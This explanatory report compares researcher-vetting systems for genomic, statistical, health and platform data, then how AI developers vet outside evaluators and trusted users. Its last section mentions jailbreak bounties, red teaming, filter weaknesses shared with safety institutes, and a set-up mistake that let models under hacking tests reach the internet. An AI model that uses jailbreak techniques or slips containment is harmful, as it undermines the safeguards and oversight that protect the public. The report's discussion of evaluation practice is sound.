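NIH wants all its controlled-access repositories to eventually use GA4GH Passports, delivered through the Researcher Auth Service, to check who has permission (*Controlled-Access Data Repository Guidebook*, 2025). Jacobs (2026), in *NIH Controlled-Access Data Repository Security and Operational Standards*, reports that the agency identified more than 40 of these repositories. Until they connect, they can use simpler identity checks.

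Adoption is widespread, but the platforms are only enforcing access decisions that have already been made. In February 2026, a BioData Catalyst *Release Note* announced a feature that lists only the datasets for which dbGaP has already approved the user's request. *Cloud-based biomedical data storage and analysis for genomic research*, a survey of NIH-supported platforms, found that most of them send applicants to dbGaP. The NIH institute that registered the study usually determines which committee reviews the request.

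Even collaborators on one project may have to apply separately. If the geneticist works with someone at another university, the guidebook requires that collaborator to submit a separate request with exactly the same title and research description. Alternatively, the two can submit a joint request signed by both of them and an official from each university.

NIH is reducing duplication mainly by centralising. An NIH filing on its data-access forms describes repositories outside genomics that have adopted dbGaP's request system to meet the new standards. A repository without an approved committee can also share an existing NIH committee. Researchers then have fewer forms to learn, and a single committee will probably treat several collections more consistently than separate committees would.

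But the guidebook also requires an NIH committee to review every request for data in these repositories, so an EGA committee's approval cannot replace NIH's own review.

### The Autism Sharing Initiative

The Autism Sharing Initiative, which became a GA4GH pilot project in 2019, had the most ambitious plan. At the time, autism datasets were in separate systems with different rules for proving permission, as Dean Hartley of the charity Autism Speaks explained in GA4GH's *New Driver Project aims to expand data sharing to accelerate autism research*.

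Under agreements made in advance, members could admit researchers whom another member's committee had approved, or open only their less sensitive data to them.

A much simpler use of GA4GH Passports was working in 2021. Autism Speaks had used them since 2019 for MSSNG, its collection of thousands of genomes from families affected by autism. Different parts of the MSSNG system checked the visas in a user's Passport before granting access, so Autism Speaks was enforcing its own decisions about its own data.

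According to *Autism Sharing Initiative*, a project summary from the Canadian technology programme Digital Supercluster, updated in January 2025, the project built its network and worked on aligning its members' policies. The technology later supported a neuroscience platform from the software company DNAstack, and several partners have connected their data or plan to. The summary doesn't include the number of partners connected or any example of a member admitting someone on another member's approval.

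Such agreements may exist without appearing in a short summary. Still, this was a favourable case for recognition because the members all studied one condition and could choose their partners. If they have not managed to accept each other's decisions, committees that know nothing about each other will find it harder.

All of Us, a US programme that collects health records and genomes from volunteers, has removed one kind of repeated review, but only for its own data. *Genomic data in the All of Us Research Program* describes its "data passport", which is unrelated to the GA4GH Passport or ICPSR's Researcher Passport. A researcher qualifies if her university has signed an agreement with the programme and she verifies her identity, completes ethics training and accepts a code of conduct. She can then start new projects without asking an ethics board to review each one. All of Us sets the terms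 for every project, so it does not have to trust another organisation's committee.

### What a trust framework has to add

The GA4GH standards do not specify whom a clearinghouse should trust. To fill this gap, Voisin and colleagues want further requirements for the organisations that run brokers and issuers, and a way to assess and certify them. Some of the requirements could come from a GA4GH security policy, but the organisations involved would have to agree on the details.

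Suppose GHGA receives a correctly signed visa from a small hospital it has never dealt with. Before relying on the visa, GHGA would need to know how carefully the hospital checks identities, whether anyone independent has inspected its systems, and who is responsible if it makes a mistake.

Assurance levels are a shared scale for answering the first of these questions. NIH uses the NIST scale, and its guidebook sets a target of level 2, which requires identity documents and a second login step.

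While a repository is working towards level 2, it can accept weaker proof of identity if it adds other checks. Staff can confirm that the applicant and her university's signing official both use the university's email domain, require a digitally signed document from the official, or search PubMed for the applicant's publications. These checks are similar to the manual ones that EGA recommends to its committees, so a repository at this stage may save little work.

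The stricter levels have also changed which logins are accepted. Researchers who had used accounts from NIH's grants system had to switch to Login.gov, a US government service, or ID.me, a private company, by 25 March 2026 to keep using controlled AnVIL data in Terra. ELIXIR, by contrast, usually relies on a login from the researcher's university. A geneticist who uses both American and European data may therefore still need two logins, even though both systems use GA4GH Passports.

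Audits show whether an organisation follows the rules. NIH's repositories must have their security independently reviewed, and must log each login, access decision and download so that investigators can trace what happened in a breach. A trust framework between independent organisations would also need a way to expel a member that fails its audit. Otherwise clearinghouses would go on accepting that member's visas.

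Agreements have to settle who is liable. Tangaro and colleagues point out that responsibility for a breach in a shared network might fall on the data holder, the body that coordinates the network, the login provider or the researcher's university. If archives recognised each other's decisions, it might also fall on the committee whose approval the others had relied on. That committee would gain nothing when another archive reused its decision, but it might share the blame if the decision was wrong. It would be sensible for the committee to refuse reuse unless an agreement limited its liability.

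NIH has most of these elements because it funds or runs the repositories and federal employees make the access decisions. Putting them in place still took years. Jacobs describes a 2021 finding by an NIH working group that the agency had no unified framework, managed risk inconsistently and had little communication between its committees. The new standards came out in September 2025, and NIH later postponed several deadlines. EGA would have a harder job because its committees belong to many institutions and it cannot order them to change.

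### Making committees' decisions comparable

A committee also needs to know how another committee works before relying on its approval. GA4GH's procedural standards are meant to make committees more consistent, since decisions can differ even within one organisation. Some committees protect data too little, and others block research that participants would have wanted.

The standards divide their criteria into "essential" and "desired". They cover a committee's written procedures and terms of reference, how it handles requests, what it does after a leak, and how researchers report their progress. If two committees met the essential criteria, each would at least know that the other had a documented process.

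That would help with some of the differences that Lawson and colleagues found in their survey, such as committees in which one person decides alone. But two careful committees following identical procedures could still disagree about what a consent form allows, such as whether "research on mental illness" includes a study of how depression affects people's incomes.

GA4GH planned to study how many committees adopted these voluntary standards. A public register of committees that meet the essential criteria would be more useful than a general survey, because a committee reviewing a visa could look up the committee named in it.

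In 2021, GA4GH also planned to investigate a more direct form of recognition, in which a committee could give a lighter review to a project that another committee had already approved for similar data. To decide which data count as similar, it would use the Data Use Ontology, a set of standard labels for what researchers may do with a dataset.

Suppose the geneticist has approval for a dataset labelled for any health research. A second committee whose data have the same label could accept the finding that her project qualifies and check only the terms specific to its own dataset. This is probably the most realistic kind of recognition, because the second committee keeps its veto and can limit its reliance on the first committee to a question both asked in the same words.

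Voisin and colleagues mention another idea that would save time without requiring one committee to trust another. A university's signing official could issue a visa stating that a particular researcher may sign data agreements for the university, so the researcher would not have to wait for the official to sign each one. The current GA4GH Passport standard does not include this visa among its five standard visa types.

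### New checks on countries and institutions

While GA4GH has tried to make approvals easier to reuse, governments have added checks that a researcher's own credential cannot satisfy. In April 2025, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) barred institutions in "countries of concern", such as China and Russia, from the agency's controlled-access data. The repository standards that followed in September are partly meant to protect Americans' health data from foreign adversaries (NIH, 2025).

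NIH would therefore have to refuse a scientist at a university in Beijing, even one with a valid affiliation, an excellent record and approval from a European committee. Some American universities are adding their own controls. UCLA announced in October 2026 that it would review data its researchers want to share with certain countries, according to the Daily Bruin's *UCLA to limit data sharing with ‘countries of concern’* (2026).

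Other rules concern the researcher's institution. NIH requires universities to protect its data to the NIST SP 800-171 standard, which has already interrupted work by approved researchers. In October 2025, a research institute at Wake Forest University temporarily paused access to dbGaP and other controlled repositories because its systems did not yet meet the standard. Wake Forest CTSI's *Important Update on NIH Data Access and Security Compliance* (2025) describes the requirements as 110 complex controls. COGR, an association of American research universities, warns that the costs are substantial, particularly for institutions without a suitable system.

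A portable credential might be more useful for university systems than for individual researchers. An independent assessor could inspect a university's system once and issue a signed statement that every NIH repository could check. The statement would have to name the system and expire fairly soon, because a university can add new computers or fall behind on updates. The university could avoid proving the same thing to each repository, but compliance would not be cheaper.

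NIH may extend its requirements. In a Federal Register notice (2025), it proposed revising its genomic data policy to remove duplicate requirements, alongside a new policy on controlled-access data. According to the CITI Program, which trains researchers in ethics and compliance, the draft would require repositories to review requests before granting access and authenticate users' identities. If the final policy keeps that wording, a repository could use another committee's approval as evidence but could not skip its own review.

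The UK took a similar step in July 2026, when the Department of Health and Social Care's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* set out how government-funded holders of genomic data should decide on access, including requests from abroad. *The 5 principles that keep our volunteers’ data safe* describes how Our Future Health, a large British health study, already makes these decisions. The study reviews the researcher, her organisation and the country where they are based, and a separate board reviews every project.

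The guidance came out soon after UK Biobank discovered, in April 2026, that someone was offering its participants' data for sale on Chinese shopping websites. UK Biobank holds genomic and health data on more than 500,000 people. The data for sale described individual participants but did not include their names. BioNews' *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* (2026) reports that the data had come from UK Biobank's own analysis platform, and that it suspended access for all researchers. An oversight committee recommended automatically blocking downloads of participant-level data and removing copies that research groups around the world still held.

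UK Biobank is also making its vetting stricter as it reopens in stages. It will review the identity, qualifications and data management ability of researchers and institutions, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), a Chinese news report. After a breach like this, a data holder will want to see the evidence for itself, so a credential could shorten the new review only if it recorded who had checked what, how and when.

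## Shared vetting in social science, official statistics and health data

Statistics agencies and social-science archives duplicate each other's vetting, as genomics repositories do, when researchers request tax records, benefit records or confidential survey answers. In the UK, several data services now accept one body's judgement about who is a suitable researcher. Elsewhere, most shared systems provide only a common login or application form.

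### ICPSR's Researcher Passport

ICPSR published its plan for the Researcher Passport in May 2018, soon after the news that a British firm had obtained the personal data of 87 million Facebook users. The University Record, the University of Michigan's newspaper, reported that the project aimed to make other data centres more willing to share their data. Under the design that Tyler and colleagues presented, the geneticist would get a restricted survey in five steps:

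1. She applies to a central issuer for a passport.
2. The issuer verifies who she is and gives her a passport. It shows the most sensitive level of data for which she qualifies for a quicker review.
3. She asks a repository for the survey.
4. The repository reviews her request and compares the survey's level with the one on her passport.
5. If the repository approves, she receives a visa from the data's custodian. It covers that survey for a set period and names the computing environment in which she must use it.

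The passport was to include verifiable digital certificates, called "open badges", for the holder's identity, qualifications, professional experience and training. It was also meant for people outside academia, and the team's sample passports included one for a *New York Times* reporter who wanted moderately sensitive data.

This division of labour was sensible because the issuer would check people and each custodian would keep control of its own data. But it would save work only if repositories accepted the issuer's checks.

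The team planned a pilot for autumn 2018. ICPSR's presentation *Researcher Passport* (2023) introduced the tool as a new login method and listed sharing verified credentials with reviewers among its future uses. In early 2024 the Researcher Passport replaced MyData, the archive's old account system, according to ICPSR's *From Plan to Reality* (2024). But ICPSR announced that users of restricted data, the people the plan was for, would stay on MyData "for now".

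Researchers applying for restricted data from ICPSR now log in to its application system with a Researcher Passport or one of the outside accounts it accepts.

Anyone can open a Researcher Passport account with a personal email address, and ICPSR warns that logging in through accounts with different addresses creates separate profiles. This matters little for downloading public data, but it would be a serious problem if profiles recorded misconduct, because a researcher could avoid the record by logging in through another account.

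No outside repository appears to rely on the Researcher Passport to vet people, and ICPSR's 2024 account of the project mentions none. The closest example was ResearchDataGov, a website that ICPSR ran for the US government's statistics agencies. By 2025, people applied for data there through the Researcher Passport system, according to the Learn & Work Ecosystem Library's *ResearchDataGov (RDG)*. The agencies still reviewed every applicant themselves.

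One likely reason for this outcome is that ICPSR could use a login immediately, while a vetting result is useful elsewhere only after other archives agree to accept it. Until they do, researchers have little reason to go through extra checks to get a passport, and archives have little reason to change their procedures while few researchers have one.

### One application form for US statistics agencies

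The US government began by standardising the application process. In 2017, a federal commission found that researchers seeking confidential statistics faced different forms and rules at nearly every agency. Congress then passed the Evidence Act of 2018, which requires the recognised statistical agencies, currently 16, to use an identical application process. *One Front Door, Years in the Making* (Garnier, 2026) describes the earlier arrangement as "sixteen front doors".

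The White House budget office issued the rules for the new Standard Application Process in December 2022. In *Establishment of Standard Application Process Requirements on Recognized Statistical Agencies and Units*, its director, Young (2022), acknowledged that a researcher's trusted status at one agency "may not transfer to another agency", and that agencies might therefore repeat costly checks.

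Suppose the geneticist wants to combine survey data from the National Center for Health Statistics with records from the Social Security Administration's research office. She fills in one form, with the affiliation and citizenship of everyone on her team, and both agencies receive it. Each agency then decides whether her project meets the same six criteria:

- It has a purely statistical purpose.
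- It respects the limits on the data, including promises to the people who supplied them.
- Its results will not identify anyone.
- Public data would not be enough.
- It is feasible, given the data, the agency's resources and the team's skills.
- It will not damage public trust in the agency.

The agencies can apply these criteria with equal care and still disagree, because they have made different promises to the public and have different resources. Some also have extra legal requirements, such as the Census Bureau, which can give access to its confidential data only if the project benefits its own programmes. Young left each agency to make the final decision about its own data.

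After approval, the geneticist must still meet each agency's security requirements outside the portal before she can get the data, according to *Standard Application Process Portal* (2025), a filing by the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, which manages the process. The US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service adds approved researchers to the department's personnel system, according to its *Data Security Requirements for Accessing Confidential Data* (2025). Universities have their own steps. At the University of Nebraska–Lincoln, researchers take the approval to a university office that reviews the terms and signs any agreement, according to Washburn's *Federal portal simplifies access to restricted data* (2026). The agency does not notify that office, so researchers who forget to do so face a delay.

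The common form saves a researcher who applies to two agencies from filling in a second form and learning a second system, but most of the work remains. NCSES estimates that an application for its own data takes an hour on average to complete, not counting the time to write the research proposal or meet the security requirements.

### Whether one agency's approval helps at another

Checks on the applicant could save more. Young set four standard "authorization levels", and each agency decides which one a dataset requires.

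| Level | What the applicant needs | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Verified identity and training | Online queries that never show the user confidential data |
| 2 | Level 1, plus signed agreements | Licensed data and some virtual enclaves |
| 3 | Level 2, plus a basic background investigation | No example given |
| 4 | Level 2, plus a more thorough background investigation | Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, the government's secure research sites |

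The policy is firm about reusing only one of these checks, the background investigation. An agency should not put a researcher through a redundant investigation while one she passed for another agency is still active. Young describes the investigation as the most burdensome part of vetting a person, so the rule could be valuable at levels 3 and 4. At level 2, where there is no investigation, researchers depend on agencies agreeing to accept each other's training and paperwork. Young asked a board of agency representatives to work on common versions of both, and asked agencies to share information about applicants' credentials "to the extent feasible".

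If an agency reused the investigation behind a geneticist's existing clearance, the geneticist could start work sooner after approval, but approval would take just as long. An agency has 12 weeks to decide on an application, or 24 weeks if several agencies are involved, and neither limit includes the time for training, agreements or investigations.

Applying to two agencies at once also has disadvantages. The time limit for review doubles, although the agencies should review the application at the same time where practicable. The researcher can't avoid the longer limit by splitting her request, because the portal accepts only one application per project. NCSES's *Standard Application Process (SAP) Reviewer Checklist* warns reviewers that a single "Not Approved" ends the review for every agency. If three agencies each had an 80% chance of approving a project and decided independently, the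 chance of all three approving it would be 51%. The real chance would probably be higher, since the agencies coordinate and use the same criteria.

So a researcher whom one agency has cleared may not need a second investigation at another, but the first agency's approval of her project does not shorten the other's review of it. Neither Young nor NCSES gives figures on how often agencies have accepted each other's checks.

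ResearchDataGov became read-only on 26 May 2026, and the process moved to a new portal at a government web address on 15 June. The SAP newsletter's *A New SAP Portal is Coming!* (2026) announced that the research company Mathematica would take over from ICPSR as contractor. Garnier reports that the application, the data catalogue and the participating agencies stayed the same. The National Science Foundation's *SAP Standard Review Criteria*, published on the new portal, repeats Young's criteria.

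The developers planned to transfer existing applications, but returning users had to create new accounts, according to Washburn. The Researcher Passport lost its most prominent use outside ICPSR. The agencies could replace it because they had used it only as a login. If they had relied on it as a credential, they would have needed a way to keep accepting it after the contract ended.

### HDR UK's Safe People Registry

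British health data are spread across many secure computing services, where researchers analyse data without taking copies away. The NHS network of these services has one national member and 11 regional ones. HDR UK, a national institute for health data research, is building a web platform where researchers and their employers can create profiles. Its *Safe People Registry* describes the project as a way to reduce repeated checks on people who use the services.

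Each profile in the Safe People Registry contains the information a data service needs to judge whether someone is a "safe" person to admit, and the service then makes its own decision. For now, the registry works more like a shared application file than a certificate. Services can join more easily because they give up no control, but they can still repeat every check.

HDR UK's goals include a common standard for verifying researchers and their employers, and a system that all participating organisations recognise. It is working with the SAIL Databank, which already runs a secure data service, and is consulting NHS data services and members of the public. Separate profiles for organisations are a good idea because a university could supply facts about itself once instead of repeating them for every employee.

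ELIXIR-UK's *Checking the paperwork* (2026) reported on 3 February that the software had recently had a "soft launch" and that HDR UK was looking for data services to try it. No trial results appear to be public yet.

A trial's most useful result would be how often services recheck information already in a profile, because repeated checks could cancel most of the saving. The trial should also measure how quickly profiles are updated after people change jobs, because services will go back to checking everything themselves if they keep finding outdated information.

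### Accredited researchers in the UK

The UK has a much stronger arrangement for data held by public authorities. The Digital Economy Act 2017 lets these authorities share de-identified data for research in the public interest. The UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Framework Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the researcher, the project and the secure computing service must all be accredited. The Authority is responsible for all these decisions, and an independent panel oversees them.

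The geneticist would need to become an accredited researcher only once, with renewal after five years, and could then work on accredited projects at any service accredited under the Act. ADR UK's *ONS launches new Research Accreditation Service* (2020) describes a single online system through which people can become accredited and access data at the Office for National Statistics (ONS) or other accredited services. The UK Data Service is also accredited until 31 March 2030, subject to annual reviews (UK Data Service, 2025).

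Accrediting the services also spares the geneticist a problem that American universities face, which is proving that their own computers are secure. She would analyse the data on a system that the Authority has already assessed.

Organisations have also started using accredited researcher status for their own access decisions. UK LLC requires it from everyone who wants to use its health studies. Research Data Scotland, which helps researchers get access to Scottish public-sector data, made it mandatory for applications to its access service from 30 October 2025, according to Research Data Scotland's *Researcher approvals and training*. It leaves the vetting to ONS and has no involvement in processing accreditation applications, according to its *Accredited researcher status introduced for research access service applications*. Research Data Scotland therefore relies on another institution's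 judgement about a person, a practice that was hard to find among genomics committees.

Several features probably make this easier. The criteria are public, so a data service knows what the status means. One authority is responsible for the decisions, so the service doesn't have to compare the standards of dozens of universities. Accredited researchers also appear on a public register, which a service can check without special software, although it still needs a secure login to confirm that the person logging in is the person listed.

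The status does not give anyone a right to data. Every project needs its own accreditation, and the authority that owns the data can refuse to share them even for an accredited project. The Act's research powers also exclude data that public authorities hold for providing health services or adult social care.

Research Data Scotland says accreditation takes about three to five weeks, well under ONS's median time for approving a project. Already being accredited would therefore save a researcher those weeks only at a service that requires accreditation before it accepts an application.

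The UK Statistics Authority's *Digital Economy Act 2017*, a consultation that closed on 23 October 2026, proposes changing the rules to accept people with either a degree that included relevant research training or two years of applied research experience. People without a suitable degree now need three years of quantitative research. The draft would also require services to take steps against anyone who hides their location and to limit access to users who are physically in the UK, so a geneticist living in the United States could be accredited but unable to work from home.

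Under another proposal, the Authority could suspend a researcher who carelessly let an unaccredited person see identifiable data, and could tell accredited services whom it had suspended. The list of suspended researchers would go only to organisations that need it, which is safer than publishing it. Researchers would have a right of appeal to the Authority, which is clearer than the two separate appeals that the planned Researcher Passport might have required.

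### Vetted researchers under the EU Digital Services Act

In the arrangements described so far, the organisation that controls the data can always refuse. The EU's Digital Services Act largely removes that choice for very large online platforms and search engines, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025), published by the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, says that Article 40 of the Act "compels" them to give data to vetted researchers. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content.

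A researcher applies through an online portal, either to the regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base or to the one in her own country. If she applies in her own country, the regulator there passes the application on, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq. The regulator where the platform is based makes the decision, and for most platforms that is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. Its *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) directs applicants to show that they meet the conditions in Article 40(8) of the Act, which include affiliation with a research organisation, independence from commercial interests and the ability to keep the data secure.

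If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" for the data. The platform can ask for changes if it does not have the data, or if releasing them would seriously endanger the security of its service or its trade secrets, but it can't refuse just because it would prefer a different researcher. According to *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026), the European Commission enforces this duty. It has already fined the social network X in a case that involved researchers' access to public data.

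Platforms opposed the rules by arguing that researchers would be careless with sensitive data, according to a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, summarised in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). Weller pointed out that the same companies regularly sell data. Some of their concerns may have been genuine, but companies also have an interest in keeping out people who might find fault with them. Having a regulator decide which researchers are trustworthy reduces that conflict of interest.

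Article 40(8) grants "vetted researcher" status only for the research described in the application. Someone who wants to compare several platforms must apply separately for each, so a team studying both TikTok and YouTube would probably have to prove its independence and security twice to the same Irish regulator.

The vetting has also been slow and strict. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes a request that a research team submitted through the Dutch regulator on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. Two of the team's members had taken part in an earlier pilot on how the procedure should work. The Irish regulator rejected the request on 19 February 2026, about 80 working days later, because it failed five of the seven conditions. The team had not proved that its members qualified as vetted researchers, given enough detail about their independence from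 commercial interests, or shown that they could keep the data secure.

These reasons concern the people and their organisation, so a good credential could have helped. A university could document its security once, and a researcher could keep a verified record of her post and funding. Under the current rules, the regulator would still have to decide for each new application whether that evidence was enough.

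By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications. A Commission official said at the time that nobody had yet obtained access but that the process was improving (Brandstätter, 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*). In mid-September, almost 11 months after the portal opened, Bruns reported that regulators had still approved none. Researchers have therefore not yet obtained any non-public data through the power to compel platforms to share it.

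The Act now covers one major AI service. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). Vetted researchers should then be able to request internal data about the risks ChatGPT poses in the EU. Anyone who wants to test an unreleased model would probably still need OpenAI's permission, since the Act requires OpenAI to provide data about a service that people already use.

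### The five arrangements compared

| Arrangement | What is shared | Who decides | Whom it binds | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher Passport | A login and profile; the 2018 plan also included verified credentials | ICPSR, for its own restricted data | No outside archive | No stated term for the account; planned visas had end dates |
| Standard Application Process | A form, review criteria and, in principle, background investigations | Each agency | 16 agencies must use the process, but none must accept another's approval of a project | An investigation counts while it is active; each project has its own dates |
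| Safe People Registry | Profiles of researchers and organisations | Each data service | Nobody | No term announced |
| UK accredited researcher | A decision that the person is suitable | The UK Statistics Authority for the person and project; the data's owner for the data | Services under the Act must exclude unaccredited people, but owners need not share data | Five years, with separate approval for each project |
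| EU vetted researcher | A regulator's decision on one application | The regulator where the platform is based | The platform | For the research described; the regulator can end access early |

Neither the British nor the European law creates a status that a researcher earns once and that data holders must then honour. In the UK, a researcher must be accredited before she can see the data, but nobody has to give an accredited researcher access. The EU requires the platform to provide the data, but only after a regulator has reviewed both the researcher and her project for that application.

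Such a law may not be needed to share checks on researchers. Research Data Scotland and UK LLC both chose to rely on ONS accreditation for their own services, so they don't have to decide who counts as a competent researcher. Each project still needs a separate decision. Of the five arrangements, only the Digital Services Act tries to solve the separate problem of a data holder that wants to keep a researcher out altogether.

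## How AI developers and safety institutes vet outside evaluators

AI developers usually decide for themselves which outsiders may test a model before its release, and on what terms. How closely they check someone depends largely on what that person wants. Suppose a biologist studies whether AI models could help someone make a dangerous virus. She could approach a developer in one of three roles:

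- **Contracted evaluator.** She works for an organisation such as METR, Apollo Research or Irregular, which tests models under agreements with developers. She wants models that the public cannot use yet, sometimes with safety measures removed.
- **Independent researcher.** She wants to try to defeat a model's safeguards and report what she finds, without losing her account or facing a lawsuit. She may also want early access.
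- **Professional user.** She designs vaccines and wants a model's help, but its safeguards block many of her questions. She wants a version that refuses less often.

A developer has to ask the same questions about a professional user's identity, employer, purpose and security as it asks about an evaluator's, even though the professional user is not evaluating the model. OpenAI publishes more about how it checks professional users than about how it checks evaluators.

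### OpenAI's checks on professional users

Ordinary models refuse many requests that could help a hacker, even when the user is trying to defend a system. OpenAI relaxes some of these refusals for people it approves through Daybreak, a programme that began as Trusted Access for Cyber. In August 2026, The Stack reported that the programme now had two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work, such as analysing malicious software. Daybreak Red adds specialised models for work such as penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses.

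An individual who wants Daybreak Blue goes through these steps, according to OpenAI:

1. She takes out an eligible paid plan and turns on stricter account security, with at least two secure ways to sign in. One must be a physical security key.
2. She proves her identity. A company called Persona runs this step, which includes a government ID and signals such as the health of her device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.
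3. OpenAI decides whether to approve her. Completing the earlier steps does not guarantee approval.

Only organisations can apply for Daybreak Red. They may have to describe their security expertise and planned work, and OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* also asks whether they work for a government. One application covers ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex, and the API, which lets other software use OpenAI's models. But organisations in Daybreak Red need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber, one of the specialised models.

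The biologist would need a separate OpenAI program, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which is open only to selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI considers each institution's biosafety, security and intended use. Approved users get more detailed answers on topics that could serve both medicine and weapons, though the models still block help with weapons.

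OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes a second programme in more detail. The applicant must prove her identity, her affiliation and her authority to apply, and the research must fit her institution's mission. OpenAI asks the institution about its channels for reporting misconduct, its controls against misuse by its own staff, and the person in charge of those controls. The institution must report any suspected misuse within 24 hours and tell OpenAI if its answers on the form change. It must also cover OpenAI's costs if misuse of its access leads to a third-party claim, unless it is a government body that cannot legally agree to this. These terms give the institution a much stronger reason to supervise the researcher than registered access in genomics does, which binds only the researcher.

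A third route gives access to GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's family of models for life-science research. Applicants fill out a *Request access* form, then complete a government ID check and provide basic business information.

| Programme | Identity | Employer | Purpose | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue, individuals | Government ID; at least 18 years old | May have to describe it | Authorised defensive work | Physical security key and a second secure sign-in method |
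| Daybreak, organisations | Verification of the organisation | Details of the organisation and any government work | Professional use case | For GPT-6 Cyber, a list of approved network addresses |
| Special access programme | Not specified | Existing service agreement | Intended use | Biosafety and security controls |
| Trusted Access for Biology Research | Verifiable identity | Affiliation and authority to apply | Research that fits the institution's mission | Controls on staff misuse, with a named lead |
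| GPT-Rosalind | Government ID | Business information | Research with a clear public benefit | Access only for people who need it, and prompt removal |

Even within OpenAI, approval for one kind of access may not carry over to another. GPT-Rosalind has two tiers, Discovery for everyday science and Research for more advanced work, and approval for Discovery does not cover Research. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* also states that approval to use the models in ChatGPT does not extend to the API, and that one laboratory's approval does not cover every other laboratory at the same university. Separate reviews make sense when the models or safeguards differ, but they make less sense when they repeat the same checks on a university for each of its laboratories.

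### Red teams and bug bounties

OpenAI asks much less of people who red-team its public models (attack them to find weaknesses). OpenAI (2023) sought experts with relevant experience and no conflicts of interest for its Red Teaming Network. Members signed non-disclosure agreements and were paid for their work, which could take as little as five hours a year. OpenAI wanted a standing group so that it would not depend on a new selection process before each major release. The network was therefore a small form of reusable vetting, though only OpenAI could use it. Applications closed in December 2023.

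In July 2026, OpenAI turned a temporary biology bounty into a continuing programme (OpenAI, 2026). It pays $50,000 for a "universal jailbreak", a single prompt that gets a model to answer a whole set of questions about dangerous biology. Applicants need to give only their name, affiliation and experience, have a ChatGPT account, and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Those who had applied to the earlier bounty did not have to reapply.

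These checks are probably light because she would be attacking a model that OpenAI already offers to the public. A successful attack is the main thing to protect, and the agreement under OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) covered every prompt, answer and finding.

Researchers can also report problems through a public bounty OpenAI (2026) opened in March for a wider range of safety risks. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* once invited safety researchers to apply for access to unreleased models.

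Some protections for independent researchers do not depend on vetting. HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, has written a "safe harbour" for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith testing, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. That promise may be more useful than a credential to a researcher who needs only the public model.

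### Contracted evaluators

Contracted evaluators get much more access to unfinished models. In answers published in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said it had given outside assessors early versions of its o3 model and the versions it was considering for release. It worked with organisations including METR and Apollo Research. OpenAI has also described the confidentiality and publication terms of its agreements with these testers.

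A contract and trustworthy staff are not enough if the evaluator's computers are insecure. OpenAI reported in 2026 that Irregular had been running hacking tests for it that were supposed to be offline, but a set-up mistake let the models reach the public internet. Background checks on Irregular's employees would not have caught the mistake. Inspecting its test system might have, but the result would have been reliable only until somebody changed the settings.

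### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic also gives selected outsiders access that the public lacks. In Project Glasswing, defenders use its models to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a June 2026 commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers have each set up their own access tiers. Some security researchers complained that they did not understand what kind of access they had received or how freely they could test.

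CyberScoop reports that Anthropic's disclosure policy allows independent researchers to do only what is necessary to prove that a flaw exists in its systems, and requires them to coordinate with Anthropic before publishing it. These rules govern conduct, and researchers can follow them without being vetted. Neither RUSI nor CyberScoop describes the identity, employment or security checks that Anthropic makes before giving someone special access.

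Google DeepMind also relies on outside evaluators, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a longer RUSI report (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026). *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all let outsiders adjust some of the settings that determine how a model chooses its words. Neither paper explains how Google vets evaluators. OpenAI's forms therefore show what one large developer asks for, and the others may ask for more or less.

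### How government institutes get access

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models for their governments. Hurel and colleagues report that the UK institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, and that CAISI has voluntary testing agreements with developers.

Both institutes received early access to o3. The American institute tested its abilities in hacking and biology, and the British institute's tests included hacking and chemistry. In April 2026, OpenAI announced in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* that both had also received GPT-5.4-Cyber, a specialised hacking model, to test its abilities and safeguards. CAISI had earlier received a preview of ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. OpenAI said the preview helped CAISI's team understand how the system worked before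 they attacked the released version.

The institutes sometimes learn about a model's safeguards as well as its behavior. Charnock and colleagues describe how OpenAI and Anthropic gave the institutes details of the filters that block dangerous requests, including known weaknesses.

None of these accounts explains how either institute screens its staff or contractors, and RUSI's report deliberately left out government testers. A developer presumably relies on the government to screen its own employees, much as a data archive relies on a university to know who works there. Contractors are harder to handle because the same person might test a model for an institute one month and for a private firm the next. If the institute had already screened that person, a developer would need to know what the screening covered before relying on it.

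According to RUSI, the EU's AI Office can require access to a general-purpose model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. Developers are reluctant to give the Office access because it is also their regulator.

### Access levels AL1, AL2 and AL3

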